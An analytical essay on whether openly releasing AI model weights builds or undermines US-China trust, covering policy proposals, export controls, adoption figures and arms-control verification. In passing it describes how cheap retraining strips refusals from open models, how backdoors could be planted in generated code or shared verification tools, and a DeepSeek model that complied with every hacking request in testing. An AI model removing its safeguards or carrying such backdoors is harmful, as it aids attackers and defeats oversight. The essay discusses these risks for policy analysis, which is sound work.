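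Of the ways open release might build trust, secure access is the closest to Xi's argument. PBS noted in its report on the speech that American-led restrictions have spurred China to develop its own technology. Just Security traces China's embrace of open source partly to those restrictions and partly to its exclusion from international forums such as the Global Partnership on AI. Xi offered other countries protection from similar treatment. He also offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars over five years. He did not claim that publishing Chinese models would make the United States trust China.

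Moonshot AI gave the speech some practical support by launching Kimi K3 the same week. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model yet released, according to Zweifel-Keegan. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thought Xi's renewed commitment was notable because observers had begun to doubt that Chinese companies could keep publishing their best models. Rising training costs made paid access more tempting, and stronger models were riskier to release. In DigiChina's *Forum*, Schaefer expected China to keep supporting open source but to test models more strictly before release. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies pointed to media reports that China might restrict foreign access to some models.

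China has also founded an international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among them. According to the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, WAICO's main functions include support for an open-source ecosystem, common technical standards and systems that work together.

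More countries signed at the end of July, including Iran, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania, Yicai reported. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was the first country to ratify and that WAICO had 38 founding members. Xinhua also quoted Guo as saying China would press ahead with setting up the organisation, focusing on practical cooperation with the Global South. WAICO is still taking shape, so nobody can yet judge it by its work.

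It is also unlikely to build trust between China and the United States. Schaefer sees it as China's bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and to get developing countries to use Chinese technology. It could still improve China's relations with member countries, which may care more about secure access to AI than about the rivalry. Zweifel-Keegan doubts they will gain much independence, since a country that adopts Chinese models may also have to follow Chinese designs and hardware requirements.

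### Scholars, developers and experts

Some Chinese scholars propose open source as a field for cooperation with the United States. Xiao Junyong, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation* (2026) just after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. The article recommends that the two countries work together on open-source ecosystems and public goods, as well as on training people and building infrastructure. It also proposes joint approaches to safety assessment and the mutual recognition of standards. Open source is one of many proposals, and the article does not explain how open source would overcome distrust.

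Kevin Werbach, a professor of legal studies at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, reached a similar conclusion from the American side. In *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (2025), he argued that the two countries were converging on support for open-weight models. This could lead them to cooperate on standards, licences and research into misuse. Joint research could examine, for example, whether developers can build in an off switch, or a digital fingerprint that would let investigators identify which model an attacker had used.

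Werbach acknowledged that the convergence was incomplete, because the leading American labs released only their less powerful models. The US government also supports open models but not the use of Chinese ones, and it ordered civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI.

Western developers and foundations usually make a different argument, about trust between the public and AI companies. In October 2023 the Mozilla Foundation, which owns the maker of the Firefox browser, published a joint statement by researchers and developers arguing that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. Zweifel-Keegan lists the usual arguments for open models as local autonomy, easier verification by researchers, access to technology that few could afford to build, and better security because many people can inspect the models.

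These arguments can apply to states, but only with changes. A German programmer might trust an open model because thousands of strangers have examined it, relying on them to report what they find. An intelligence agency might suspect that some of those strangers work for a rival state, and would probably want to repeat the important tests itself. Open weights allow this, which is an advantage over a closed model. But the agency may keep its findings secret, in which case they don't increase anyone else's trust.

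The Fortune commentary, published in August 2026, argues that Chinese models need not send data to China, because Americans can run them at home or through an American hosting company. A ban would therefore make Americans pay more for AI without protecting their data. The point about data is sound, but it does not address worries about a model's behaviour, such as a backdoor in the code it writes. The writer also says that American laboratories and technology executives had by then begun to argue for open source.

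Earlier evidence of shared views comes from interviews by the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank. Between March and June 2024, Xu and Castro interviewed 19 experts from China and five from the United Kingdom, who worked at universities, research institutes, technology companies and consultancies. Each interview took about an hour. Participants could choose one recorded conversation or several short unrecorded ones, and the researchers grouped their answers by theme.

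All 24 experts said open models had significant benefits. They thought outsiders could inspect open models more thoroughly than closed ones, and that openness encouraged collaboration and built networks of experts. Two of the four mechanisms, inspection and contact, thus had support in both countries. The experts' main worry was malicious use, but they believed a determined attacker could misuse a closed model too. A Chinese and a British expert made this point in almost the same words.

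The experts were much less hopeful about cooperation between governments. Twenty named geopolitical uncertainty as the main barrier, two named cultural differences, and two named the limited involvement of technical experts. They also disagreed about who should lead. Several of the British experts suggested a country outside the US-China rivalry, such as their own. All the Chinese experts preferred the United Nations or another body that excluded nobody, and they tended to see the United Kingdom as part of the same Western group as the United States.

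The interviews cannot show what experts in either country think in general. Xu and Castro chose participants for their expertise, not at random, five people are too few to represent British opinion, and no Americans took part. The models of early 2024 were also far weaker than those of 2026, so the experts might now worry more about releasing the strongest ones. Still, the results suggest that agreement about the value of openness is not enough, since these experts already agreed and most still expected politics to get in the way.

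### A proposal for joint rules on open models

Kristy Loke, a research fellow who studies China's AI governance, and Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who works on AI safeguards, published a more specific proposal in The Wire China in June 2026. They suggest that the American and Chinese governments begin their cooperation on AI with rules for open-weight models. American media had reported that the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors was on the agenda for Trump and Xi's meeting in Beijing in May.

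Supporters argue mainly that agreed standards for open-weight models would be unusually easy to check. Researchers anywhere can download a model and test whether it meets the standard, without special equipment or the developer's permission. Neither government would have to take the other's word for the result. Open release also avoids much of the trade-off between verification and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman identified in arms control, because a developer that publishes its weights has already decided to let rivals examine them.

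Loke and Casper also argue that both governments want open models to thrive. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan endorses them as a source of innovation. China treats them as central to its industrial strategy. Its enthusiasm grew after DeepSeek's success in early 2025 showed that a Chinese company could compete near the frontier despite the chip controls.

Both governments also have reason to fear an accident. Open models were only a few months behind the best closed models, and Anthropic's Mythos had already shown how dangerous those closed models could be in cyberattacks. People with limited computing power can modify an open model for harmful purposes. National restrictions do little to contain open models. China blocks Hugging Face, the largest Western platform for sharing them, yet Chinese companies account for 41% of the models downloaded from it. A serious incident could turn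 the public in both countries against open models, which is why Loke and Casper warn of a "Chernobyl Moment".

The two countries have begun to examine these risks separately. China's internet regulator urged developers of open models in 2025 to look harder for security flaws, and a think tank close to the government tested 15 leading open models for programming. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, has examined open models, including DeepSeek's.

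Loke and Casper would start with a technical working group instead of a treaty. Policy and technology specialists from both countries would meet regularly to share concerns and good practice, with advice from leading developers. If this went well, they could agree on standards for high-risk open-weight models and use the group to clear up misunderstandings. Later they might agree on red lines for closed models too. The standing dialogue that Trump and Xi announced in September 2026 could host this group.

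Loke and Casper propose that the two countries cooperate on governing open models. They value openness because it makes compliance visible, so any trust would come from seeing the other side keep an agreement. This is a narrower claim than the idea that open release itself creates trust. A government could accept their proposal even if it believed that its rival publishes models for entirely selfish reasons.

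Testers could not check everything that an agreement might cover from the weights alone, though. They could directly test a rule that a model must not help a beginner make a biological weapon, but they would need the developer's records to check a rule that it must spend three months testing before release. A test after release may also come too late, because nobody can recall the copies if the model fails. The working group would probably have to arrange some checks before publication, and those would need more cooperation from the developer. A company that disliked the standards could avoid them by keeping its model closed, which would leave the other country with less to inspect.

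Loke and Casper recognise that distrust could undermine the plan. Chinese policymakers value open models partly because they weaken the effect of American chip controls, while American officials worry about China's lead in open models. Either side might be tempted to use safety standards against the other. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models, so strict standards would mainly restrict them. If Washington proposed such standards, Beijing would have reason to wonder whether they were meant to improve safety or, like the chip controls, to slow China down.

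## The case that open release deepens mistrust

Critics of open release make two arguments, and a person can accept one and reject the other. The security argument is that a published model strengthens everyone who downloads it, including the publisher's enemies. The competition argument is that companies and governments publish models to win users and influence, so a rival has no reason to find a release reassuring. People who worry about security tend to want fewer releases of powerful models by anyone, while people who worry about competition usually want more releases by their own side.

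### Copies that nobody can recall

In November 2026 the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They compared the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress received a warning about that equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Years later Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees' chairmen expect models to be harder to remove, because anyone can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from.

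The comparison between telephone networks and AI models works better for tracing a product than for controlling it. A telephone network depends on its supplier for repairs and updates, while a downloaded model runs without further contact with its developer. But that independence also means the developer cannot help if the model turns out to be dangerous.

Developers also give up most of their safeguards when they release a model openly. They can no longer screen requests or suspend accounts, and users can train the model further on examples of compliance until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that this retraining costs a few thousand dollars in computing power.

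Some models refuse few harmful requests even before anyone modifies them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked one DeepSeek model for help with hacking and online scams, and the model complied with every request. Comparable American models refused nearly all of them, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank. This difference matters less for open models, since an attacker could remove the refusals from an American open model too.

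Developers who publish a model's weights cannot choose who uses them. Hostile armies and criminal groups can download the weights on the same day as a friendly country's hospitals. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still reduce the danger, but only if applied at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them.

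Such a release could damage relations even if the developer meant no harm. If criminals used a modified Chinese model to shut down American hospitals, officials in Washington would have to decide, probably with little evidence, whether Beijing had been careless or complicit. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, suggests that a cyber catastrophe blamed on a Chinese model could bring recriminations like those China faced over the Covid pandemic.

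### A smaller lead leaves less room for caution

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness would put more developers close to the frontier when someone is about to build superintelligence. By openness he mainly meant publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as practicable. He reasoned that developers with the same algorithms would differ mainly in computing power and data.

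A close race makes it harder for the leader to pause. Bostrom imagines a safety mechanism that developers can finish only once the rest of the system works, and that takes another six months. A developer with a one-year lead could finish it and stay ahead, but one with a three-month lead would be overtaken, perhaps by a less careful competitor. A close race also discourages safety measures that make a system less effective. If a safe version ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer well ahead of the others could use it and stay ahead.

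The number of competitors also matters, because it takes only one to go ahead without safeguards. Suppose each developer near the frontier independently has a 10% chance of doing so. With three developers, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. With ten, it is about 65%.

*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. A six-month pause, the length Bostrom uses as an illustration, could use up all of that lead, though the estimate covers only cyber capabilities.

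Bostrom's argument only partly fits the present situation. He was considering a world in which developers generally share their code and ideas, but today's leaders keep their best methods secret while companies trailing them publish. A Chinese release helps other followers catch up, which shrinks the leader's margin even though the release does not reveal how OpenAI or Anthropic trains its models.

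The argument also assumes that a leader with time to spare might use it to work on safety. Chinese officials have little reason to count on that, and they may consider a wide American lead more dangerous than a close race. Bostrom himself thought closer competition would make a small group less likely to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI, but would also make global coordination less likely. Such coordination may be necessary if AI makes attack much easier than defence.

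He expected the short-term effects of openness to be mostly good, and he favoured openness about safety measures and goals. But he was concerned about publishing the methods that make systems more capable.

### Security worries on both sides

The House committees now consider the danger immediate. They cite a September 2026 report in which an American frontier developer found that Z.AI's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits, or working attacks on software flaws, without human help. The developer rated this ability comparable to that of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called the Z.AI model the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released.

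American laboratories have acted on similar worries about their own models. Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to organisations it trusted, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers did. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its gpt-oss models for more safety tests, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that nobody could recall the weights after release. OpenAI's researchers then trained the larger model to be as harmful as they could in biology and hacking. They judged that it remained below the company's high-risk threshold, and OpenAI released both models in August.

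Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, worries more about the spread of open models than about their political values. In an interview that Gardels quotes in *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, he said he was sure the Chinese shared his concern, since people could misuse the models against either government. He wants developers to build in safeguards that users cannot easily remove. He also proposes that each country tell the other before it trains something completely new at the frontier.

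Chinese officials also have security worries, though partly different ones. In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. According to CNAS (2026), the options went as far as barring public release. Nine days after the Reuters report, Xi called for more open source at the World AI Conference.

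On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. The ban would also cover AI agents that serve national defence, core government work or key information infrastructure. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reports that the draft would also cover the highest-ranked general models.

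Beijing's draft rules on AI exports cover models deployed abroad that contain restricted technology, but exempt access through a company's servers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). If the final rules follow this pattern, foreigners could rent some Chinese models but not download them, and would lose the secure access that makes open models attractive.

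Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that China described the revision as routine and not aimed at any country. Webster had argued in August that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness against control. He thought Chinese officials might tolerate open releases for some time because the Americans, with more advanced models, would probably run into unexpected dangers first. China could watch what happened and block its next release if necessary. An American who accepts this account could fairly complain that China was leaving the United States to discover the risks.

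### Closed models leak too

The usual reply is that withholding a model's weights does not keep its abilities private for long. In February 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone had posted the weights online. Distillation, the subject of the American complaints against Chinese companies, can also pass on some of a closed model's abilities without anyone stealing its weights.

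Secrecy still gains time, which Bostrom thought a careful leader would need. A distilled model usually lacks some of the original's abilities, and the original's developer can close suspicious accounts or repair a weakness. Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, also doubts that copying explains most of China's progress. He thinks Kimi K3 is too close to the best American models for distillation alone to explain it, and credits Chinese talent and resources.

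Webster offers another reason for caution about the security argument. Anthropic was able to use Mythos to find serious flaws because it had skilled specialists and a great deal of computing power. A release makes a decisive difference only to attackers who have the skill, computers and motive but lack a good enough model, and Webster does not know whether many such groups exist. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, and it is harder to restore an ability left out this way than to remove a refusal.

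Many American companies oppose restrictions for a more practical reason. On 24 July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and two dozen companies including Microsoft and Meta published a letter asking policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. They argued that restrictions would leave the field to Chinese laboratories that faced no equivalent limit, as the risk consultancy AKE Group reports. OpenAI signed a few days later, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). The argument could be right even though Nvidia benefits from open models, which people need chips to run. But it is about American market share and gives China no reason to trust the United States.

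The security argument would be stronger if investigators found attackers or armies using a new open model to do things they could not have done with older open models or accounts on closed ones. It would be weaker if stolen or distilled copies spread nearly as fast as published ones. Counting the crimes that involved an open model would not settle the matter, since the criminals might have managed with other tools.

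### Release as a form of competition

The U.S. federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) openly treats the release of models as a contest. It says that open models help start-ups, researchers and organisations whose data is too sensitive to send to a supplier. It also says that these models could become global standards, which gives them "geostrategic value", and calls for leading open models "founded on American values". The plan leaves the decision to publish with the developer, but promises support such as easier access to computing power. It also directs CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions.

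Some members of the Trump administration worried that China was already benefiting from knowledge the United States had shared, according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025). The administration's AI plan still supported openness, because the United States might gain more by supplying the models that others build on. In a 2025 commentary, the British think tank Chatham House judged that *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners*.

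*Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) compares the American AI plan with China's and finds that both call for open models, though they differ in approach and level of detail. The study, published by the research organisation RAND and summarised by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats these models as a source of soft power, the ability to influence others by attraction instead of force or payment. To counter Chinese influence, Daniels and Dohmen recommend more American support for open models, revised export controls, and incentives for companies to use permissive licences. They accept that open release is a form of competition and conclude that the United States should do more of it.

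Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who has worked at both Google and the Chinese company Baidu, says open models can give a country influence in two ways. People get answers that reflect the developer's values, for example when they ask about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Companies that build products on a country's models give that country more say over how the technology develops. The second kind probably lasts longer, because a user can retrain a model to answer political questions differently but may have to rebuild a product to replace the model.

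Some Americans describe dependence as the aim of open release. *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (Jamison, 2026) argues that a country with a technological advantage can either guard it or spread it until the rest of the world "gets hooked", and that the United States should spread it. The House committees found similar language from researchers at a Chinese state academy, who wrote of combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Readers in either capital could quote such passages as proof that the other side's openness is meant to create dependence.

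### Why Chinese companies publish

Chinese companies have commercial reasons to publish their models even without a government plan. Webster points out that DeepSeek's success showed other start-ups how much attention an open model could bring, which helps them attract investors and staff. Start-ups also have too few chips to serve many users while training their next models, but if they publish the weights, other companies can run the models for users. Alibaba has a different motive, since people who use its Qwen models may go on to rent computing power from its cloud service.

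These interests can also lead a company to stop publishing its models' weights. In early 2026 Alibaba kept the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 on its own servers, probably for business reasons, Webster thinks. It published the weights of its top Qwen 3.8 model but, like Moonshot, sought a share of the revenue that other companies earned from hosting it. The House committees report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

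The Chinese government gains from the releases too. They spread the use of Chinese technology around the world and may improve China's reputation, according to Webster. Cheap open models also make it harder for American companies to charge high prices. Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, found that in January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost about a quarter as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for the same score on a general capability index. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) includes both prestige and the wish to undercut American companies among its explanations.

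The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, notes that Chinese armed forces and government offices can run open models on classified data without relying on a foreign supplier. It calls China's support for open weights a deliberate response to the country's shortage of computing power. Luong leaves open whether China prefers openness or has adapted to necessity. If necessity is the main reason, the policy could change when Chinese companies have enough chips to serve users worldwide themselves.

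### What the adoption figures count

Chinese open models have become very popular, but published figures measure different things. CEPA reports a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Hugging Face study of downloads, and a much higher estimate by investors. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises the House report's figures for individual companies.

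| Published figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 17.1% Chinese, 15.8% American (CEPA) | Shares of model downloads in the MIT and Hugging Face study | How much people use a model after downloading it |
| 41% Chinese (Loke and Casper) | Share of models downloaded from Hugging Face, cited in June 2026 | The same, and downloads from other platforms |
| Over 100,000 Qwen derivatives (Luong) | Modified versions on Hugging Face by March 2026 | Whether anyone uses them |
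| Up to 80% of American AI start-ups (CEPA) | An estimate by venture capitalists | How many start-ups use open models at all |
| About 80,000 interactions a day (Bot Mutiny) | Conversations handled by an Airbnb assistant that runs on Qwen | All other companies |

Timing probably explains part of the difference between 17.1% and 41%. The MIT study covered downloads up to August 2025, and Chinese companies released many popular models afterwards. The denominator also matters. Chinese and American developers together account for about a third of downloads in that study, and the rest includes other countries and uploaders with no clear affiliation. If only Chinese and American downloads were counted, the Chinese share would be 52%.

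Researchers also have to decide whether to count an American company's modified version of Qwen, a Chinese model, as American or Chinese. In any case, downloads are only a rough measure of use. An automated system may download the same model hundreds of times, while a hosting company can download it once and serve millions of people. Hugging Face's figures also miss much of the activity in China, where the government blocks the site, so developers often use domestic platforms.

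The 80% estimate is the easiest to misread. It appears to come from the investor Martin Casado, who was speaking of start-ups that already used open models. If a quarter of all start-ups used open models, 80% of that group would be a fifth of the total. That would still be a large number, but it would not mean that most American start-ups rely on Chinese AI.

These figures don't measure dependence directly. That would require knowing how much work it takes a company to change models and whether it has a good alternative. The House committees say that replacing a model can take months, but also that much of the use is hard to track.

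### Self-interest and shared benefit

A release can help other people even if its developer acts from self-interest. Airbnb runs its modified Qwen models on American infrastructure and had paid no Chinese developer for them, according to Bot Mutiny. Alibaba may have gained reputation and perhaps future customers, but Airbnb got a useful product and kept control of it. Bostrom lists commercial reasons for openness, such as giving software away to sell support for it, and users can rely on such software without believing that the company is generous.

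Self-interest may even make a release more predictable. A company that profits when others build on its models has a reason to maintain them and fix faults, and will lose customers if it betrays them. As Loke and Casper noted, the two governments also share an interest in preventing a serious accident. But mutual benefit need not reduce a rivalry over which country gains more, and Washington has responded to the popularity of Chinese models mainly by trying to replace them. A bill that Congress advanced in September 2026 would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

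An article in Lawfare argues that neither country will win the contest outright, because the people who adopt models deliberately avoid relying on one supplier. A company that can switch easily is hard to exploit. But the article also warns that a strong position becomes more valuable the longer a country holds it.

The competition argument would be stronger if developers tightened their licences or withheld new versions once many users depended on them, or if a government used that dependence to extract concessions. Evidence against it would include developers who keep publishing when it costs them sales and governments that accept safety standards for their own companies' models. Alibaba's changes of course suggest that commercial advantage matters a great deal, though they do not show an attempt to trap users. China's final export rules will be a better test because they will show whether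 Beijing still lets foreigners keep copies of its best models when it can stop them.

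## The case for sharing safety research and tests instead of models

A developer can keep a model private and still tell a rival how it tests the model for dangerous abilities. Several specialists on US-China relations prefer this to publishing the model or keeping everything secret. They want the two countries to share what makes accidents and misuse less likely and withhold what makes models more capable. Sheehan (2026) suggests in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that if a technique would make a model "25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable", Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it.

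Even competitors have a self-interested reason to share some safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by scientists from several countries, points out that nobody benefits from AI accidents or from criminals misusing AI, because the harm can reach everyone. Choosing which research to share is hard because the same research often makes a model both safer and more useful.

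### What rivals could study together

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) begins with the reasons rivals have shared strategic technology in the past. Sometimes neither can manage a danger alone, which is why China and the United States agreed to work together against money laundering through cryptocurrency. The leader can also benefit from sharing its technology, as when the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links in the early 1960s. These devices prevent unauthorised people from detonating a nuclear weapon, and the early ones were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons themselves.

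Rivals may also cooperate to become more predictable to each other. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, with sensors limited to an agreed resolution. The host country could inspect the aircraft first. The United States and Russia have since left the treaty. Rivals may also cooperate to share costs, as with the International Space Station.

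Bucknall and colleagues then identify four ways that joint research on AI safety could backfire. It could advance AI capabilities in general, or help one rival more than the other. It could expose other secrets, such as a power grid's weak points, which researchers study to estimate the danger from AI cyberattacks. It could also let one side sabotage the other, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They assess four areas of research for these risks.

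| Area | Example | Main risks | How rivals could reduce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer used to train a model | Inspectors learn about hardware and security; one side plants a flaw that lets it cheat | Check only claims that both sides already know; let outsiders examine the tools |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A state or company shapes the standard to its own advantage | Write down established knowledge; avoid detailed security practices |
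| Infrastructure | Testing software, or a shared computing centre | Either side uses it to build stronger models, or tampers with it | Share general testing software instead of computing power |
| Evaluations | Measuring whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | The tests reveal ways to get more out of a model, or sensitive knowledge about targets | Work on less sensitive subjects, such as false or biased answers, or on making tests more reliable |

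Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be the less challenging areas. Verification research mostly produces ways to confirm developers' claims. For example, a method for proving how much computing power went into a model doesn't improve the model. Protocols mostly put into writing what both sides already know, so neither has to reveal much.

Evaluations are riskier to share because testers try to get the best possible performance from a model. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. A rival that learned a new technique like this from a shared test could immediately use it in its own products.

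Verification tools could contain a planted flaw, so Bucknall and colleagues propose that rivals develop them as open-source software and pay outsiders to look for flaws. This would give both countries a reason to trust the tools even if they kept all their models closed.

Their ranking is a reasoned judgement, not based on measurements. It also leaves out the size of the benefits of cooperation, so the safest area need not be the most useful one. A common definition of an AI incident would pose very little risk to either country, but it would prevent fewer disasters than a good test of whether a model can help with biological weapons. They do not advise rivals to avoid cooperating on evaluations and infrastructure altogether.

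### When inspection reveals too much

Joint research on verification is much less intrusive than verification itself, which might involve one country's inspectors entering the other's data centres. Such inspections have to catch cheating without leaving the inspected state too exposed. Coe and Vaynman (2019) analysed this trade-off between transparency and security in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*.

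Their model makes both requirements precise. Let λ be the chance that a secret attempt to build a forbidden weapon succeeds within a given period, and τ the chance that monitoring detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The cheater loses the benefits of the agreement in either case, because the new weapon becomes known once it exists. If the agreement is worth *S*, the weapon would bring a gain of *G* and the attempt costs *k*, then cheating does not pay as long as

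[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

This does not discount future gains and losses. As an invented example, let *S* be 4, *G* be 10 and *k* be 0.4. If an attempt has a 20% chance of success, monitoring has to catch at least 25% of the attempts that have not yet succeeded, and if the chance is 40%, it has to catch about 83%.

Now suppose that any inspection able to catch more than 60% would reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. A deal is then possible for the slower weapon, with monitoring anywhere between 25% and 60%, but not for the faster one, even though both states would be better off with a deal. AI is likely to resemble the faster weapon wherever a laboratory can make large gains within months. A data centre may also hold trade secrets and military work unrelated to the inspection.

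Iraq's dispute with United Nations inspectors shows how badly weapons inspections can go wrong. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that ran his personal security. That office also hid the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to go there. But the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Many American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

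Some negotiators have found a way around the trade-off. In the 1980s the Soviet Union and the United States wanted to ban intermediate-range missiles, but neither wanted the other's inspectors in its most secret factories. The Americans devised a sensor for missile plant exits that showed whether a departing missile was banned without revealing technical details of the permitted ones. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987. The sensor could not catch every violation, but Coe and Vaynman point out that an agreement does not need perfect monitoring.

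*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) predicts that AI agreements will face problems similar to those of nuclear arms control, including the protection of sensitive information. It adds that governments would probably tolerate less cost and intrusion in checks on AI than in checks on nuclear weapons, because they gave AI security a lower priority. Governments have since given AI security a higher priority.

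### What one evaluation would disclose

The same trade-off applies to a single test of a single model. Suppose an American company tests how well its unreleased model can attack computer systems. It runs the model in a sealed environment with 100 programs that have known flaws, and software counts how many the model breaks into. The company could then share the result, the method or access to the model with a Chinese institute.

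| What the company shares | What the institute could check | What China could gain besides reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| The result: the model broke into 62 of the 100 programs | Almost nothing, since it has to take the company's word | An estimate of how far the company has got, and perhaps of which software American models attack best |
| The method: the programs, the instructions and the scoring software | Whether the test is a good one, and how Chinese models do on it | A ready-made exercise for training a model to hack, and techniques for getting more out of a model |
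| Access to the model through the company's servers | Whether the reported result is right | Answers to use for distillation, and knowledge of the model's weaknesses |
| The model's weights | Whether the result is right, and much about how the model works | The model itself |

The table shows why it is hard to reassure a rival without also helping it. Sharing only the result helps the rival least, but a result is also the easiest thing to invent. Giving access provides the strongest proof, but it also reveals the most.

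A company could share less revealing versions of each. It could report only whether the model had passed an agreed danger threshold, not the score, much as the sensor at the missile plant reported only the type of missile. A rival would also learn less about how close the race was, which the formal models of technology races suggest can matter. The company could share the software that runs the test without the 100 programs, and let each country supply its own. Bucknall and colleagues point to early experiments with secure environments in which testers can evaluate a model without seeing private test data.

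The institute would still need to know that the company had tested the right model, since it could submit a weaker version than the one it uses itself. Open-weight models largely avoid this problem, so the rules Loke and Casper propose begin with them.

### Exchange, certification and notification

In the Brookings Institution paper *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose that technical experts from both governments meet regularly to share what they know about testing models and making them safer. The countries would not negotiate or exchange promises of restraint, because each would adopt a safety measure only if it thought the measure worthwhile regardless of what the other did. The first topics could be cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and failures such as faulty code that could cripple critical infrastructure.

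MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls and Chinese access to the strongest American models off the agenda. Anthropic had already refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos. The experts could discuss how to make open models more secure, but the Americans should not press China to stop publishing them. Beijing would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its industry in the name of safety.

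Sheehan calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel" and argues that it does not depend on trust. American officials could not just take a Chinese colleague's word that China took a danger seriously, but after several hours of technical discussion they would usually know whether the colleague understood it and had worked on it. This is evidence of competence but only weak evidence of intentions, so an American would still have to consider what China stood to gain by acting. Without such contact, Sheehan expects each government to assume the other is ignoring safety completely.

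A more ambitious plan would give models safety certificates. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes that a neutral technical body set safety standards covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Authorised auditors would test models against these standards before release, including open Chinese ones. American law could then bar cloud companies and platforms such as Hugging Face from hosting foreign open models that had not passed. China might set up a similar system or rely on the American one. Without such security guarantees, MacCarthy expects each country to end up banning the other's models, at considerable cost to the American companies that use Chinese ones.

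Interest in pre-release rules extends beyond American publications. Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese outlet Caixin in November 2026 that the official dialogue should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

Certification would require much more trust than exchanging methods. An auditor can download an open model, but needs the company's cooperation to test a closed one. American companies would be reluctant to admit auditors Beijing trusted, and Beijing would have little reason to believe auditors chosen only by Washington. Neutral inspectors would solve this only if both sides believed they were impartial and not infiltrated by any intelligence service, as Coe and Vaynman warn. A certificate for an open model would also provide little information about modified copies. If platforms had to check only foreign models, Beijing could reasonably call the rule a trade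 barrier.

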